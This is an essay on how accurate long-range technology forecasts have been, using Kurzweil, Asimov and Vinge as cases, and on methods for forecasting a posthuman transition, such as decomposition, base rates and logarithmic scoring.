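Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who graded the prediction recalled, in a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, marking the first part false and the second true.

Reviewers can agree on what the roads were like and still score Kurzweil's forecast about intelligent roads and local roads at 0%, 50% or 100%. He got half of it right if it counts as two predictions, but he scores zero if it counts as one, because there were no intelligent roads. A reviewer who leaves out anything too obvious to deserve credit would drop the part about local roads, and Kurzweil would again score zero. A generous reviewer might count a motorway with sensors and automatic speed limits as intelligent and give him full marks.

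### "Fine" or hopeless?

The same kinds of choice explain much of the disagreement between the two best-known reviews of futurists. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted to test people who had thought about future technology but hadn't become famous for being right about it, so he chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research, a consultancy, searched about a third of the writers' non-fiction and scored every prediction it found as right, wrong, or ambiguous. It also rated how far each prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its day.

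Karnofsky counted only predictions with a horizon of at least 30 years and left the ambiguous ones out of his percentages. The middle column below includes the ambiguous ones as misses.

| Writer | Right, leaving out ambiguous cases | Right, counting ambiguous cases as misses | Right among difficult predictions, leaving out ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 35% | 48% (10 of 21) |
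| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 40% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 28% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that people in 2014 would use their phone screens to read documents and books, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

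Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Most had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Among those he could score, the business writer Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu scored Kurzweil on a list of 59 predictions that a business partner had cited as evidence that Kurzweil was 86% accurate. Luu took each prediction literally, counted near misses as wrong and ignored statements that something "may" happen. He complains that Arb gave credit for one such statement, that computers' power to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest".

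Stricter scoring explains only part of the gap. Luu accepts that the three novelists would still do much better than his futurists if the novelists' near misses were counted as wrong. The two reviews mainly looked at different people, and Luu's were mostly known for bold claims. His percentages also come from small samples, since he read only about half of Kaku's book.

Karnofsky argues that even if today's forecasts about AI are no better than a novelist's casual guesses, they are good enough to take seriously. That seems right. But a 45% hit rate for a mix of predictions about satellites, telephones and factories is weak evidence about the chance that people will live to 200, because predictions about bodies may be less accurate than predictions about machines.

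### Early, late or never

The examples below suggest that they do.

| Field | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Computers throughout business (Kahn and Wiener, 1967) | 2000 | On time |
| Computing | Reading documents on a phone (Asimov, 1964) | 2014 | On time |
| Computing | Fully convincing virtual touch (Kurzweil, 1999) | 2019 | Not yet |
| AI | Computer beats the best human at chess (Kurzweil, 1990) | 2000 | Three years early |
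| AI | Phones that translate conversations (Kurzweil, 1990) | Early 2000s | At least ten years late |
| AI | Ultraintelligent machine (Good, 1965) | 2000 | Not yet |
| Longevity | Life expectancy over 100 (Kurzweil, 1999) | 2019 | About 79 in the United States |
| Longevity | Life expectancy rising by over a year every year (Kurzweil, 2001) | 2011 | Not yet |
| Human modification | Child grown outside the womb (Haldane, 1924) | 1951 | Not yet |
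| Human modification | Hibernation for months (Kahn and Wiener, 1967) | 2000 | Not yet |

Ten hand-picked examples can't establish a rate for each field, but the ratings of Kahn and Wiener's list show a similar split. In 2020, a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* also thought Kurzweil had been much better at predicting software than hardware or biology.

In AI the sceptics have made mistakes too. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly foresaw that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, a problem most AI researchers underestimated. But he also suggested that computers might be close to the limit of what they could do. Scoring only the optimists would miss errors like this one and make forecasts of rapid progress look worse than forecasts of slow progress.

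Optimists about ageing have mostly responded to missed dates by setting later ones. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. In 2016 he expected this by 2029, and he now says the early 2030s.

### What the recent AI results change

Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023 without a superhuman intelligence, so his main prediction failed. His outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed, and recent progress has made it seem much less far-fetched. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and by 2026 Anthropic said Claude was writing most of the company's code. These systems already outdo most people at some difficult mental work, but they have yet to surpass the best humans in every area. The six models in METR's test added little to what expert researchers had already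 achieved.

Metaculus users' median date for general AI is 2032. If a superhuman system arrived that year, Vinge's 1993 forecast that it would take 30 years would be off by nine, a respectable error for a forecast that old. But the Metaculus question requires only that a system pass a fixed set of tests, so a superhuman one could take longer. Vinge also predicted the end of the human era, which has not happened. It might not happen soon after a superhuman system is built, since people could keep control of the system.

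Recent results support Kurzweil's predictions more. He has said since 1999 that AI will reach human level in 2029. Most experts once considered that date far too early, but it is now only three years before the median forecast on Metaculus. Some of his failed software predictions, such as the translating telephone, now seem to have been wrong only about timing.

Armstrong suggested scoring the predictions for 2019 again in 2029 and 2039. If Kurzweil tends to be ten years early, most of them should be true by 2029. If change takes twice as long as he thinks, they should be true by 2039, forty years after he made them. The same corrections would move his 2005 prediction of the singularity from 2045 to 2055 or 2085.

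Both corrections assume that all of Kurzweil's predictions run late by a similar amount, but his predictions about biology don't seem to follow any consistent delay. This matters for 2045 because he expects people to merge with their machines, which requires changing bodies and brains as well as improving software. Recent AI progress is good evidence that he was roughly right about software. It will improve his record on biology only if AI leads to treatments and implants that work. So far, no one has lived longer than Jeanne Calment or used an implant to think better than an unaided person can.

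## Why is this so hard to forecast, and what methods help?

Much of the disagreement over Kurzweil's record was about what his words meant, and forecasts about posthumans are even harder to interpret. The transition to posthumanity also has no close precedent and may be many decades away, and most people who write about it already have strong opinions. Several methods help, though none can give a reliable date.

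### Writing a question that someone can settle

Forecasting researchers use a "clairvoyance test". A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will humans become posthuman by 2100?" fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask which definition of "posthuman" to use.

A better question would be whether, before 1 January 2100, at least ten people aged 110 or over will each finish an officially timed marathon in under six hours, with birth records from early childhood to prove their age. Requiring ten runners stops one extraordinary person from settling the matter, and requiring birth records helps prevent disputes over age. In 2011 Fauja Singh, a British runner who gave his age as 100, finished the Toronto marathon in just over eight hours. Guinness World Records refused to recognise him as the oldest marathon runner because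 he had no birth certificate.

The second question is clear but narrow. A world with a trillion digital people might have no runners aged 110, so a forecaster would need separate questions about healthspan, intelligence and digital minds.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* also warns that nobody may still be reliably measuring a variable when a forecast falls due. A good question therefore names a second source in case the first one closes. One of the article's examples, a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, is easy to check. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high.

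### Choosing a comparison

Forecasters often start by asking how often similar things have happened. The answer depends on what they count as similar, even for something as well defined as a new nuclear power. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) counted three countries that declared themselves nuclear powers between 1988 and 2022, which is under 2% of the world's countries. But its forecasting questions covered only plausible candidates, not places like Iceland and Fiji, and the answer was yes for 12% of the 25-year questions.

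The choice of comparison matters far more for the transition to a posthuman condition. If the transition resembles the start of farming or industry, the historical rate is two events in about 10,000 years, or 2% per century. If it resembles the innovations that Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000, the rate is about 45%, the share that arrived on time. The first comparison ignores how much faster science moves now, while the second includes many modest inventions. Trying several comparisons at least shows how much a forecast depends on which one is used.

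### Forecasting over decades

Most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few famous successes or failures, because a proper experiment takes at least ten years. Tetlock and his colleagues already had old forecasts to test. They had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table combines all three periods.

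| Forecasters | Events rated above 50% that didn't happen | Events rated below 50% that did happen |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts, on nuclear weapons | 23% | 2% |
| Others, on nuclear weapons | 45% | 4% |
| Border experts, on borders | 24% | 9% |
| Others, on borders | 27% | 10% |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons, even 25 years ahead, but not forecasts about borders. Accuracy fell over time on both subjects, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all for 25-year forecasts.

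This is encouraging but limited evidence. The samples were small, and the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. Tetlock and colleagues describe the exercise as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Nuclear programmes also tend to give years of warning. A treatment for ageing probably would too, because animal studies and clinical trials would come first, but a breakthrough in AI might come with much less warning.

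People also tend to underestimate how a small chance accumulates over time. Someone who gives the transition a 5% chance in each decade should give it about a 30% chance over the next seventy years.

A good forecasting record can be misleading when the event is rare. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, while the others put it at 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. A forecaster who gives every radical change a zero chance will have an excellent record until one happens.

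The usual score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, does little to discourage this. If a rare event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a penalty of 0.98, and one who gave it 10% gets 0.81. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes, which would make those penalties 4.6 and 2.3.

### Routes that depend on one another

Suppose there are five routes to a posthuman condition, each with a 10% chance of succeeding by some date. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10%.

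The truth is probably in between. Suppose that all five routes require AI that can do research, and that such AI has a 20% chance of arriving in time. Once it arrives, each route has a 50% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 19%.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) saw the existence of several routes to superhuman intelligence as a reason for confidence. In an email discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), one participant likewise argued that "you only need one path to go somewhere". But Vinge said three of his four routes depended on better computer hardware, and he later noted that the fourth, biology, indirectly did too. If hardware had stopped improving, progress on all four routes would have slowed.

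### Vivid stories and absurd ideas

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters to estimate probabilities for the following year. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break would then follow. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine.

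People can make the same mistake with stories about posthumans. Someone might predict that a company in Singapore will use AI to find a rejuvenating drug by 2048, the drug will work in people, the rich will buy it first, riots will follow, and by 2060 governments will provide it to everyone over 50. This sounds more convincing than the claim that someone will invent such a drug. But even if each of the five parts has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier parts have happened, the whole story has only a 17% chance.

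People also dismiss ideas because they sound absurd. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Later that month Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and a reactor was running by 1942. Most absurd-sounding ideas are wrong, so strangeness is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it isn't evidence about what cells or computers can do.

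The same person can overestimate the probability of a particular story and underestimate that of the broader possibility it belongs to. She might give a 1% chance that anyone will have lived to 200 by 2200, then hear a detailed account of how it could happen and give that account 10%. At least one answer must be wrong, because the account is only one way for someone to reach 200. The two mistakes needn't cancel out, so it is safer to judge the broad possibility first and then divide its probability among the stories.

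### Who makes the forecasts?

People who expect posthumans soon have more reason to write about them than people who find the idea silly. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) collects essays from many of the best-known writers on the subject. One of its editors, Max More, ran a company that freezes people after death. Among the contributors, Aubrey de Grey was chief science officer of a foundation for research on ageing, and Randal Koene had founded an organisation devoted to copying minds. They knew a great deal about their fields, but few people take such jobs if they think the goal is impossible.

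For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment, hoping to get a wider range of views, and 13 did. Those who didn't included the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted that progress would level off, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad DeLong. I. J. Good and Hans Moravec didn't comment either, so likely critics weren't the only ones who stayed away.

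Debate may not correct the imbalance. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, gave specialists and superforecasters four months to persuade one another about threats to humanity. Neither side moved the other much. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, perhaps because they knew more or because worried people are more likely to become specialists.

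Interest in a subject doesn't always make people exaggerate more, though. Tetlock and his colleagues had expected nuclear experts to exaggerate the danger of new nuclear powers. The experts did overestimate it, but by less than the comparison group.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers came to use the prediction as a timetable for their research, which helped make it come true. A confident forecast about treatments for ageing could similarly attract the investment needed to develop them.

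Warnings can prevent the outcomes they predict. Before 2000, programmers warned that many computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed. If warnings about designer babies persuade governments to ban germline editing, a forecast that such babies will soon be common may turn out to be wrong because people believed it. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving two probabilities, one with a ban and one without.

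### Does prediction stop at superhuman minds?

Vinge described the arrival of superhuman intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded". He wrote that science fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he said that events after that point were "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

Replying to Hanson's commentators in 1998, Vinge defended a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level thought could understand higher minds at least in general terms. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, though he still intuitively favoured the stronger claim.

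In the email discussion, the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that even insects can, in a sense, predict some human behaviour. A butterfly avoids large animals, which often saves it from people who want to catch it. Its instincts contain a crude but useful model of humans. Humans might likewise predict a few things about posthumans without understanding most of what they think. This is compatible with Roden's view that posthumans could be extremely strange.

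Vinge's limit also applies mainly to what happens after superhuman minds arrive. To estimate when they will arrive, forecasters have to predict the work of human engineers and of AI systems that aren't yet superhuman. They could therefore forecast the date accurately and still have almost no idea what would follow.

Bostrom adds that the distant future isn't always harder to predict than the near future. It may be hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to predict that she will reach her destination within five hours. The comparison works only if the destination is known, and for humanity it isn't. Bostrom tries to narrow down the possible destinations by arguing that most paths lead to extinction or posthumanity.

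He also points out that ruling out even one scenario is a kind of prediction. For example, the oldest person alive is about 117, so nobody will have lived for 500 years by 2100, regardless of new technology.

### A forecast worked from start to finish

A forecaster can make a hard question more manageable by splitting it into steps. Take the question about ten marathon runners aged 110 or over. They would have to be born by the end of 1989, so the youngest would be about 75 in 2065. The four probabilities below are rough guesses, chosen to show the method:

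1. AI can do most biomedical research by 2050: 40%.
2. If so, doctors have a treatment by 2065 that makes old people much younger: 50%.
3. If AI can't do most biomedical research by 2050, doctors still have such a treatment by 2065: 10%.
4. If there is a treatment by 2065, it works well enough, and reaches enough people, for ten of them to run the required times before 2100: 40%.

The chance of a treatment is 0.4 × 0.5 with the AI plus 0.6 × 0.1 without it, or 26%. Multiplying this by the 40% in the last step gives about 10%.

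The next table changes one guess at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Guess | Low and high values | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most biomedical research by 2050 | 20% to 70% | 7% to 15% |
| Treatment by 2065, with such AI | 20% to 80% | 6% to 15% |
| Treatment by 2065, without it | 2% to 25% | 8% to 14% |
| Ten runners, if there is a treatment | 15% to 70% | 4% to 18% |

The answer is under 1% if every guess is set to its low value and 44% if every guess is set to its high value. The last guess makes the most difference, so learning how well rejuvenation works in 75-year-olds would help more than running another survey about AI. Even if the AI were certain to arrive by 2050, the answer would only double, to 20%.

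Splitting a question into steps can also mislead. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined chance of 11%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. The post *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that over long periods there are so many conditions that trying to account for them seems futile. But the number of steps shouldn't affect the answer if a forecaster estimates each step's probability assuming the earlier steps have happened, and includes the other ways of reaching the same result. Here, leaving out the route without AI would lower the answer from 10% to 8%.

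### Watching for early signs

A forecaster can also decide in advance which developments would change her mind. Suppose she gives a treatment for ageing a 20% chance of arriving by 2065. She thinks a drug that makes old dogs measurably younger has an 80% chance of appearing by 2035 if the treatment will arrive on time, and a 40% chance if it won't. If the drug appears by 2035, the odds she gives the treatment double, and its probability rises to 33%. If the drug doesn't appear, the probability falls to about 8%.

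Vinge suggested such a sign in 1998. He expected growing complexity to stop progress towards superhuman AI if programmers kept building large systems by conventional engineering, but he thought a singularity was likely if they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology. Developers have since taken the second approach, as today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which they train on data instead of writing out every rule. This supports Vinge's view only modestly, because training could work very well and still fall short of superhuman intelligence.

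### Physical limits and scenarios

Scientists can sometimes show that a technology is possible long before anyone can build it. Bostrom recommends doing this through what Eric Drexler calls "theoretical applied science", which uses established physical laws and computer simulation. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations showing that a rocket could reach space, 54 years before Sputnik. His equations showed what such a rocket would need but not when someone would build it. The method is also harder to apply to ageing, because nobody can calculate a treatment's effects on a whole body from the laws of physics.

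Scenario writers describe several possible futures in order to prepare for them. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) advised his audience not to "buy a single grand projection". He offered four scenarios and admitted that no such set covers every surprise. Three of the four were based on what happened to Moore's law, so they left out much of what might happen in biology or politics. Scenarios are useful for finding early signs and weak points in a plan, but they are a poor way to estimate probabilities because people find vivid, well-written stories too convincing.

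### Plans for more than one future

Some decisions don't require a precise forecast. Denmark, for example, links its pension age to life expectancy. If people live longer, they work longer, and nobody has to predict in 2026 how long they will live in 2080. The rule would work much less well if medicine added years of frailty instead of health, so a better rule might also consider how many older people are fit to work.

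A plan can seem to work in more possible futures than it does. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), Vinge called self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth the best hope for long-term survival. Such settlements could protect humanity against a nuclear war or an asteroid, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence, as MacAskill points out.

Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who study science policy, argue that accurate prediction is irrelevant to preparing for the future. They think societies need knowledge, close attention to the present, healthy institutions and an ability to learn from experience. Bostrom replies that all of these depend on prediction. Experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and choosing a resilient institution means predicting what it will have to withstand. A pension office prepared for people to live 80 to 120 years could still fail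 if they lived to 500, or if most applicants were copies of the same person.
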